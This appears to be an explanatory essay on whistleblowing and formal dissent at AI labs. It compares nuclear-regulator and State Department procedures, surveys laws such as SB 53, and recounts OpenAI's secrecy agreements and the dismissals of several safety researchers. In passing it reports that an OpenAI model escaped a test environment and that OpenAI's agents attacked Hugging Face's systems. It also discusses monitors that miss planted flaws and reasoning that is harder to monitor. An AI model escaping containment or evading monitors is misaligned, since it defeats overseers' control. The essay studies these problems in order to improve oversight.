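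AIWI doesn't give the number of people it interviewed or surveyed, or the share who gave each answer. Unhappy employees may also have been more willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation. The quotations therefore show that some people feel this way, but not how many. They do resemble the answers of the office workers in Milliken and colleagues' study, who feared being labelled a troublemaker more often than losing a job or promotion.

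The labs could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how long each takes and how many of the people who file them leave within a year. The Future of Life Institute gave a score of 0 to all nine companies in its index for measuring effectiveness in this way. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review compliance with its policy, and it has informally shared some usage figures. One of the institute's benchmarks for good practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

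Employees have some reason to distrust internal channels, since a company can more easily punish someone whose report it knows about. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to people who report financial wrongdoing. About three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter internally, and 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. If the same three-quarters applied to everyone who reports to the SEC, those who had first gone to their employer would suffer retaliation about six times as often as the rest. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures describe different groups.

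Some advisers therefore tell whistleblowers to avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. Following this advice could protect the researcher, but the lab would then hear about the 71 later, or perhaps only from a regulator.

People who have used a company's channel without success may turn to the press. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. He never meets the people whose companies listened to them, so his experience can't show how often the channels fail.

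### Other labs

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, although Google's code of conduct lists ways to report concerns and forbids retaliation. The company gave unusually strong answers in the 2025 survey, saying its policy promises an acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90, and lets whistleblowers go to regulators or other outside parties if the company misses a deadline. The 2026 index nevertheless gave the company 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback, and outsiders can't resolve the contradiction without seeing the policy.

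Meta has a general whistleblower policy that outsiders can't read, and told the institute it was developing a separate process for AI risks. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but every report will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer. These recipients can act on a warning, but the chief AI officer may also be responsible for the model it concerns. Meta was the only company to score points for training its staff to use the system.

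At the end of 2025, xAI's policy explicitly covered only violations of law. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect them, set no deadlines and listed no specific forms of prohibited retaliation. On the institute's 10-point scale for policy quality, xAI scored 1.0 in 2026, against 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Meta. Mistral and Alibaba scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The scores partly reflect how much each company discloses, since the institute gives 0 wherever it has no information.

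When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's co-leader, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, so they may not cover a warning about the monitor's falling score. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter in June 2024. They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation.

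California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly fills the gap. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). These companies may not retaliate against a covered employee who warns the authorities that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts the public in "specific and substantial" danger, or that the company has violated the act. They must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois's SB 315 contains matching provisions.

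AIWI lists further duties under SB 53, including quarterly reports on whistleblowing to the company's officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to any of these, or to monthly updates. But it appears to let all staff use the anonymous channel, which the law requires only for covered employees.

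According to AIWI, "covered" includes only employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The researcher probably qualifies because testing the monitor is her job, but the contractor may not.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, a catastrophic risk under SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The researcher would have to link a disaster of that size to a monitor that misses 29% of planted flaws. If the lab had violated the act's safety requirements, she might do better to argue that instead.

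EU law protects more people. A 2019 directive covers those who report suspected breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, and in November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for sending such reports. OpenAI's appendix for EU countries lists contractors, former employees, job applicants and suppliers among the people protected. It also acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes to the media if earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Someone in Paris could therefore be protected for telling a journalist something that would be treated as a leak in San Francisco.

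The directive still protects only reports of a suspected breach. But the AI Act imposes duties on how companies test their most capable models and manage the risks, so a badly run safety test is more likely to count as a breach than before the act. Each new safety duty makes more concerns reportable under laws with this limit.

The US has no single federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Most protections cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and some exclude people who report only inside the company. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protect only employees who have reported to the SEC. This gives employees a reason to go to the SEC first, even when a manager could have fixed the problem.

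Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would cover reports made inside or outside the company. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. Congress had enacted none of these by 20 August 2026.

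Federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts haven't required a catastrophe before somebody can speak up. They are advocates, and Koch helps lead AIWI, but the standard is easier to meet than California's. Their example is the OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body might have had no protection under current law.

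AI companies have objected that such laws could expose trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, although Anthropic later supported SB 53. This is a real concern, but a law can limit the risk by protecting reports to regulators but not to rivals or the public. OpenAI (2026) already similarly forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures.

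Even Grassley's bill might not cover every serious worry. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law built around public health might not clearly cover unfamiliar risks, such as AI that is unusually good at persuading people. The word "specific" could also be a problem for the researcher, because she can say how many flaws the monitor missed but not what the model would do with them or who would be affected.

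## Formal dissent procedures and the duty to answer

Whistleblower protection can help a researcher who objects to a release keep her job, but it may not get her an answer. Some laws require companies to update people who file reports, but an update such as "review complete" wouldn't tell her why the release was going ahead. A formal dissent procedure obliges somebody with authority to consider her objection and reply with reasons, usually in writing.

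### Why a reply matters

An employee who raises a concern learns something about her employer, which affects what she does next time. Suppose the researcher thinks her lab is equally likely to act on 40 percent of concerns or to ignore them all. Her p, the chance that speaking up changes something, is 0.2, as in the original example. She reports the 71, and the release goes ahead anyway. That alone makes her think it more likely that the lab ignores all concerns, so p falls to 0.15. Raising a similar concern next time would be worth 15 − 12 − 3 = 0.

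Suppose a lab that weighs concerns gives detailed reasons for 80 percent of its refusals, and a lab that ignores concerns does so for 20 percent. If she gets detailed reasons, p rises to about 0.28 and the next concern is worth about 13 points. If she doesn't, p falls to about 0.05 and the next concern is worth about −10 points. A well-explained refusal can therefore leave her more willing to speak up than she was at the start. But if every lab sent the same polite letter to everyone, she would learn nothing from it and p would stay at 0.15.

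Danielle King, a psychologist at Rice University, conducted two studies of rejected ideas with her colleagues Ryan and Van Dyne. Government Executive (2019) reports that people whose supervisors had rejected an idea offered more suggestions later if the supervisors responded properly. King recommends "sensitive explanations", since managers can't adopt every idea. Her master's thesis, *Voice Resilience* (King, 2015), treats speaking up as part of an exchange in which an explanation can partly make up for inaction. This research concerned suggestions, which are probably easier to refuse gracefully than warnings. A tactful manager could also keep people talking without weighing what they say.

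Hospital staff often complain about getting no reply to incident reports. In a Kuwaiti survey, *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77.4 percent of respondents had filed no report in the past year. Lack of feedback discouraged 31.3 percent from reporting, and long, complex forms discouraged 30.3 percent. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes a survey of 251 nurses in seven Iranian hospitals. Lack of feedback was a barrier there too, as were fears of blame, demotion and financial penalties.

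In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a South African doctor said that junior doctors had little motivation to fill in reporting forms because "we don't even know what happens to them". Stock replies such as "we are recruiting" frustrated some clinicians in *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, while visible results and constructive feedback motivated staff to report. These studies record the reasons staff give. Tracking the number of reports at a hospital that started answering every one would better show whether replies increase reporting, especially if a similar hospital that didn't was tracked too.

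### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most detailed procedures for answering dissent, the Differing Professional Opinion process. The NRC created it in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). NASA also added a process for resolving dissent after it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*.

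An NRC employee or contractor can use the differing opinion process to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process lets staff object to a document while it is still a draft. The NRC (2023) directive sets out the steps for a differing opinion, with the following targets.

| Step | What happens | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the objection qualifies | 10 |
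| Informal settlement | The objector and the decision maker try to agree | 10 |
| Panel | Officials appoint reviewers, normally three | 10 |
| Report | The panel investigates and writes its conclusions | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager decides and explains why | 30 |
| Total | | 135 |

The objector files a form that describes the agency's position, what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency doesn't change it. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Normally she must discuss the problem informally before filing. If she wants to hide her name, a manager can submit the form for her and relay messages. Fully anonymous objections have to go through a different channel.

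The dissenter can nominate panel members, and one of the three should normally come from her list. No member should have authority over her, and as far as possible none should have helped to form the position she disputes. Before the panel investigates, it agrees with her on a short summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a question she didn't ask. Her qualifications and possible motives aren't supposed to affect the review. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that because the panel has at least three members, those sympathetic to her won't have a majority.

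The panel only advises. A senior manager, usually the head of the office that produced the disputed document, makes the decision and sends the objector a memo with the reasons. An employee then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners who run the agency. The agency aims to decide an appeal within another 77 business days. Contractors can't appeal. Objectors still have to carry out work that follows from a decision they think is wrong.

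When the case closes, the NRC posts the file on an internal website so that other employees can learn the outcome, though it may restrict access to sensitive files. The objector can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name, but management decides. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

### Few cases and fear of retaliation

NRC staff rarely use the process, although the agency makes thousands of decisions a year. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions in the decade from 2004, of which 24 had led to decisions and one had been withdrawn by its author. An NRC response to a Freedom of Information Act request (2018) lists 23 more from the start of 2014 to August 2018, 11 of them in 2017. It also lists 67 non-concurrences. Staff settle most disagreements informally, so these counts can't show how much dissent there was.

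In 2014, the agency surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing opinions and still worked there. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. But the survey left out anyone who had filed an objection and then quit, and employees can feel heard even when their objections don't change the decision.

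People who had used the non-concurrence process were much less happy. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three-quarters of those surveyed reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities and 25 percent reported verbal abuse. Only 32 percent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. They may have been less happy because non-concurrences go through the managers already handling the document, whereas an outside panel reviews differing opinions. But both groups were small, so the difference could easily have other causes.

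The agency's inspector general had examined some of these complaints in 2010. He confirmed that several people had received lower ratings right after they objected, but couldn't establish that the objections were the cause. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains a later internal study that found no conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive. The study found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years, but nobody kept a central record, and employees who feared retaliation might also have feared reporting it.

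According to the study, perception is "as important as reality", because even a false story about a ruined career can silence people. In a 2015 survey, about 15 percent of staff said they wouldn't use the formal processes, and 82 percent of those gave negative consequences as the reason. A third of all staff thought using the processes harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know. Even so, the share who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015. The formal processes may have helped, but the agency was also trying to improve its culture in other ways.

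A lab that copied the procedure would therefore need to protect dissenters after the decision as well as answer them. If the researcher gets a careful three-page reply and then a bad review, her colleagues will probably hear more about the review than about the reply.

### Slow answers and repeated objections

The researcher has three weeks, or 15 business days, before the release. The 135-day target is nine times as long, and the NRC didn't always meet it. In NRC's *DPO-2006-004* (2010), the case took from 30 May to 18 December 2006 to reach a decision, and the objector then appealed. In NRC's *DPO 2005-002 Case File* (2008), the objector filed in January 2005 and was commenting on the panel's report in March 2007.

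*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, collected more than 400 complaints and suggested problems from interviews, surveys and earlier audits. People who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the process worked, while those who decided the cases mostly worried about how much time it took. Managers also complained about staff who raised the same issue again. Harrison recommended keeping the process open to everyone but allowing a quick decision, without a panel, on a repeated objection if it contained no new information and had already been thoroughly reviewed.

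The agency went much further in March 2026, under pressure from Congress and an executive order to speed up its work. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency cut the target for differing opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, and now aims to finish non-concurrences in 11 to 15. Staff who review an objection work on nothing else until they finish. The agency also checks whether it has already answered the objection and uses a screening tool to rank its safety significance. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. The changes resemble the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's (2025) advice to match the effort spent on each objection to its safety significance.

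Mike King, the executive director for operations, argues that many objections aren't very important for safety and that reviews will remain just as thorough. Two trials are too few to confirm this. Ranking objections by importance makes sense when staff have limited time, but it can prejudge the dispute. If the person screening the researcher's objection assumes that somebody changed a setting, the 71 looks trivial and gets a brief review, which is less likely to reveal that the assumption was wrong. A lab could reduce this risk by ranking objections by how much harm would follow if the objector were right.

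Repeated objections are also harder to recognise in an AI lab. A nuclear plant may have the same design for decades, but a lab's next model could make an old worry urgent. If the monitor catches 71 planted flaws this time and 60 next time, the researcher has new information even though her argument hasn't changed.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department uses a simpler procedure for disagreements that no test can settle. It created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when leaders weren't hearing accurate accounts from the field and leaks were increasing across the government. POGO calls it a reporting mechanism, meaning that it makes sure leaders know about a disagreement, whereas the NRC's process is meant to resolve one.

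Under State Department rules, an employee who disagrees with a foreign policy can write to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state. That office passes the message to senior officials, acknowledges it within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation, but no independent panel decides who is right.

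Employees can sign a message together, as 51 did in 2016 to urge military strikes against the Syrian government. The number of signatures made the message hard to dismiss as one diplomat's eccentric view, and Secretary of State John Kerry met some of the signers. But the message reached the press, and President Obama didn't order the strikes.

In January 2017, about 1,000 State Department employees signed a memo opposing President Trump's order banning travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The draft circulated among embassies to collect signatures, and journalists had it before the department's leaders formally received it. Asked about the signers, White House press secretary Sean Spicer said, "They should either get with the program or they can go." The administration replaced the order after courts blocked it, so it is hard to tell how much the memo influenced the decision.

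Each signature on a memo makes it safer for the next person to sign, just as each objection at a release meeting makes the next one safer. But organizers have to show the memo to everyone who might sign, and any of them could leak it. Once it is public, leaders may treat it as an attack and reply to the newspapers instead of the people who wrote it. An AI lab could limit this problem by letting staff sign objections in a system that blocks copying, though someone could still photograph the screen.

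A smaller group can sometimes send a more useful warning. In July 2021, 23 employees at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The government fell a month later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message and replied. When a congressional committee demanded a copy in 2023, the department resisted, partly because it feared that disclosure would discourage future dissent. It eventually let committee members see the message with the names removed.

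POGO found few public cases in which the State Department's dissent channel had changed policy. In one, the diplomat David Holmes objected in 2013 to the confusing division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan. The diplomats' professional association gave him an award and credited him with making leaders reassess their approach. Another former diplomat, Elizabeth Shackelford, wrote that the channel was more like a shredder than a suggestion box. Either view could be right, because successful objections may stay secret. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* points out that the NRC publishes how often staff use its process and how cases end, but the State Department doesn't. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell how well the department's channel works today.

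### Which procedure suits a lab?

The researcher's objection to the monitor's score resembles an NRC case because reviewers can test it. Jacob Coxon's objection to the race between AI companies was more like a State Department dissent. A lab needs a way to resolve technical disputes and a way to put broader objections in front of its leaders. If it sends every objection to a technical panel, the panel will probably reject those like Coxon's as outside its scope.

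Labs' published rules contain parts of a formal dissent procedure. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards before a release. In the April 2025 version, executives, overseen by a board committee, can reject the group's recommendations. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate those reports.

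Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to update the board regularly on substantial cases. Like the separate reporting policy that followed, this route helps someone who can point to a broken commitment. It is less useful to the researcher if the commitment only requires "adequate" monitoring, because she is disputing whether 71 is adequate.

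Neither company's public rules clearly entitle a researcher who objects to a written decision with reasons, or clearly require the record of a release decision to include staff objections. Some teams may do both in practice. But a researcher who doesn't know whether her objection reached the people deciding on the release can't learn much from their decision.

Papers that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) send to the commissioners should include any significant differing opinions. If a formal case concerns the paper, the case file must be attached. In a paper on changes to inspections, for example, staff told the commissioners that they had considered an alternative view from a non-concurrence. A lab could similarly attach every unresolved safety objection, with a reply from the person who rejected it, to the document its chief executive signs before a release. The executive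 could still approve the release, but couldn't later claim not to have known about the objections.

### Answering without changing anything

A company can also have a dissent procedure that never changes its decisions. An objector may fill in a form, meet a panel, receive a thoughtful reply and go back to work, while the company does what it would have done anyway. Executives can then cite the procedure as proof that they listen.

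Senior people at the NRC told Harrison that they would keep the formal processes even if these never changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a way to be heard and answered. That is a respectable reason for a public agency, but a lab that wants to catch dangers needs more, since a reply can keep a researcher willing to speak up without making the model any safer. Harrison recognised this problem and named two failures to avoid: somebody with a sound objection never raises it, or she raises it and nothing changes.

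A lab could check for the second failure by reporting to its staff how many objections led to a delay, a new test or some other change. It could also review rejected objections a year later to see which were right. If few objections led to changes, that might mean most were weak. But if the lab rejected 30 in a row and ten later proved correct, the procedure would be failing even if the objectors were satisfied with it.

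The researcher's case could fit into her three weeks. She files her objection on the first Monday. On Tuesday, two reviewers from outside the release team agree with her on exactly what is in dispute and order the rerun, which takes a week. By the second Friday, a manager who hasn't promised anyone the release date decides what to do and writes down why. That leaves five working days for an appeal to a board committee. If the company has a compelling reason to release the model before the appeal ends, the chief executive has to record that reason next to the objection.

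Most staff could then read the file, without the details that would help someone evade the monitor. The agreements the researcher signed when she joined would determine whether she could show the file to anyone outside the company.

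## Secrecy agreements and rules on talking to outsiders

The researcher's agreements matter even if she never shows the file to an outsider, because her manager's reply depends partly on what he thinks she could do next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordering the rerun would do him 10 points of harm in lost time and embarrassment, and an outside inquiry into a warning he ignored would do him 40. If he sees a 5 percent chance that she would go to a regulator, the expected harm from ignoring her is 2 points, so he ignores her. If he sees a 30 percent chance, the expected harm is 12 points, so he orders the rerun, even though she hasn't gone to a regulator or threatened to.

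Hirschman thought exit could work this way too, since managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But the outside route may also make her manager see her as a possible leaker. Suppose the route raises her chance of getting a delay from 0.2 to 0.35, but this suspicion raises her chance of career damage from 0.2 to 0.3. Speaking up internally is then worth 35 − 18 − 3 = 14, which is still better than the original 5.

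Vague secrecy rules can deter staff from taking that route even when the lab would allow it. Suppose the lab would be happy for her to ask a third-party evaluator about the 71, and she thinks asking has a 0.3 chance of leading to a delay. But the rule bars staff from sharing "sensitive" information without authorisation and doesn't define "sensitive". She thinks there is a 0.15 chance that somebody will later call the number sensitive and dismiss her, which she counts as a loss of 200. Asking is worth 30 − 30 − 3 = −3, so she doesn't ask. If a written rule allowed her to discuss test scores, and this lowered the chance of dismissal to 0.02, asking would be worth 30 − 4 − 3 = 23.

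### Most people who go outside start inside

SEC figures on whistleblower award recipients suggest that most insiders don't skip internal channels, although executives sometimes fear that an outside route will tempt staff to do so. According to the agency's annual report for 2021, more than three-quarters of the insiders who received awards had first gone to their employer or understood that supervisors or compliance staff already knew.

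That definition is broad, because someone who assumed that her boss knew about the problem may never have told him. The figure also covers only people whose reports led to an award and leaves out everyone whose company fixed the problem, so it can't show how often internal reporting works.

The SEC's whistleblower rules are meant to keep outside reporting from discouraging internal reporting. If an employee reports to her company and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as if she had come to it on the day she reported internally, so she doesn't lose her place to a colleague who went straight to the SEC. Taking part in the company's own process can also increase her award. A lab could do something similar by letting staff take a safety concern to an outside evaluator if it goes unanswered for a fixed time. For a release three weeks away, that time would have to be closer to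 five days than 120.

### Agreements that outlasted the job

Until May 2024, according to Kelsey Piper's reporting in Vox, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

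Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause allowing it to do so. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity, and it released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual.

A threat like this can work without anyone carrying it out, since a person deciding whether to sign sees only what she could lose. Secret agreements also affect those who stay, because when a safety researcher resigns and says nothing, her colleagues can't tell whether she was content or bound to silence. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained them, and said it was removing them and wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising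 safety concerns.

In June 2024, the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had complained about gaps in whistleblower law published their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
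- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets.
- It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI has gone furthest on the first of these, but reports to its anonymous line still go through its own Compliance team. Public criticism had become common by September 2026, when OpenAI researchers were posting on X about the chance that AI would kill everyone.

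There has been the least change on the last principle. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns (2026) treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, with limited exceptions in the EU. Staff may report to an "outside authority", but the policy defines this as a public body such as a regulator, the police or Congress, so a non-profit that tests AI models doesn't qualify. A researcher therefore needs authorisation to talk to such an evaluator, and the policy doesn't specify who can give it or how.

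### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future superintelligent systems, for allegedly leaking information. Two months later, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written a document of ideas about safety and security, removed what he thought was sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said this was normal practice at the time. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

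Aschenbrenner had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He says the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal and disagreed with his description of its security.

Both explanations could be partly true. He might have broken a rule that colleagues also broke, and lost his job over it because the memo had annoyed people. Outsiders can't tell this kind of selective enforcement from ordinary enforcement unless somebody checks what happened to the colleagues.

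### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "parted ways" with three people. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A detailed report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, came out in late August.

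Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. His research was close to the invented researcher's problem, since he had been working out why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, also took part in the Hugging Face investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

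All three had been outspoken. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was free to say so.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. Each also described on X what the company had told them. The table combines the letter with their X posts, as reported by NPR and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

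| | Reason each says OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, stated orally and without examples | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistaken click within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and he removed sensitive details from what he sent out |

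Korbak added that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The three also denied some things that OpenAI hadn't publicly accused them of. They wrote that they weren't the source for an article in The Information about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and that the article had damaged their own work. They said they had heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but that nobody at the company had raised this with them.

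OpenAI rejected their version. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the three went public. The leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

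The two sides agree that OpenAI had given Korbak the job of dealing with METR, and that it dismissed the three, citing their handling of information. Both say they want outside evaluators, models that people can monitor, and open discussion of safety. They disagree about whether the three broke any rules, how clear the rules were, and whether the three's contact with outsiders or their opinions played a part in the dismissals.

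OpenAI's accounts of METR's role are hard to reconcile. The first news reports said the alleged violations included work with an outside evaluator. A week later, the company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with such a group, in NPR's paraphrase. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to METR. These accounts could all be true if the work with METR was one of several alleged violations. But employees couldn't have learned from them whether it was still safe to answer METR's questions.

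In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, sees a contradiction in OpenAI's conduct. Altman had called it "a great idea" to give evaluators access like an employee's. Two days after signing a White House pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, OpenAI dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The timing looks bad, but the dismissals don't strictly contradict either statement. A company can promise to open certain records to an evaluator and still object when an employee decides alone which others to send. Koch and his co-writers campaign for whistleblowers and, like everyone else outside OpenAI, had no access to its evidence.

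### Do staff know where the line is?

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues claim that OpenAI treated them unfairly. They also write that if conduct that was normal last month now leads to sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI says its policies were clear.

A researcher can understand the rule "Don't share sensitive information without authorisation" and still not know whether a test score is sensitive or whether her manager's informal approval counts as authorisation. Balesni says that he coordinated with board members and top executives and kept his own managers informed. If so, he had good reason to think the company supported his project, but an investigator could fairly distinguish that support from permission to send out each document.

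Balesni's defence also resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both men say they removed the sensitive parts before sharing material with outside experts, and that colleagues did the same at the time. Each relied on his own judgement of what was sensitive, and in each case the company apparently disagreed afterwards. OpenAI had lost a researcher and suffered considerable embarrassment over the same argument in 2024, so it had reason to write down who decides what is sensitive. It may have done so in a document outsiders haven't seen.

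The Hugging Face investigation made clear rules harder to write. Nobody had investigated such an attack before, and according to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Korbak needed to win METR's trust while protecting records of how the agents had broken in, some of which could presumably help another attacker. Someone in that job will sometimes have to answer a question before a rule exists. Wang's case is different, because a rule against reading other people's email needs no explanation. Her case depends on whether she opened the message by accident and whether the company really dismissed her for opening it.

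The letter is better evidence about OpenAI before the dismissals than after them. Its writers had good reason to be bitter, yet they say they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the week they left. Their claim that former colleagues are now afraid rests on what those colleagues told them, and people in touch with three dismissed friends are probably more worried than the average employee.

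### What colleagues learn from an unexplained dismissal

An employee who hears of such a dismissal can become more cautious without misjudging anything. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her lab punishes dissent. She estimates that speaking up has a 0.6 chance of damaging her career if the lab punishes dissent, and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of the chance of damage is then 0.2, as in the original example, where speaking up is worth 5.

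Now the lab dismisses an outspoken colleague and says only that he mishandled information. If a lab that punishes dissent is three times as likely to dismiss someone like him as a lab that doesn't, she should now put the chance that hers punishes dissent at 43 percent. Her estimate of career damage rises to about 0.31, so speaking up is worth about −2 and she keeps the 71 to herself. The effect on her is the same even if the colleague was dismissed for selling secrets to a rival, because she can't tell.

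Knowing whether the people dismissed had criticized the company doesn't help much in explaining why they were dismissed. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition, so if the company wanted to punish people for speaking out, it had hundreds to choose from. That counts somewhat against the simplest version of the accusation. But Korbak and Balesni also spent much of their time talking to outsiders, which gave them more chances than most employees to break a rule about information or annoy an executive. Both explanations therefore predict that the company would dismiss the same people.

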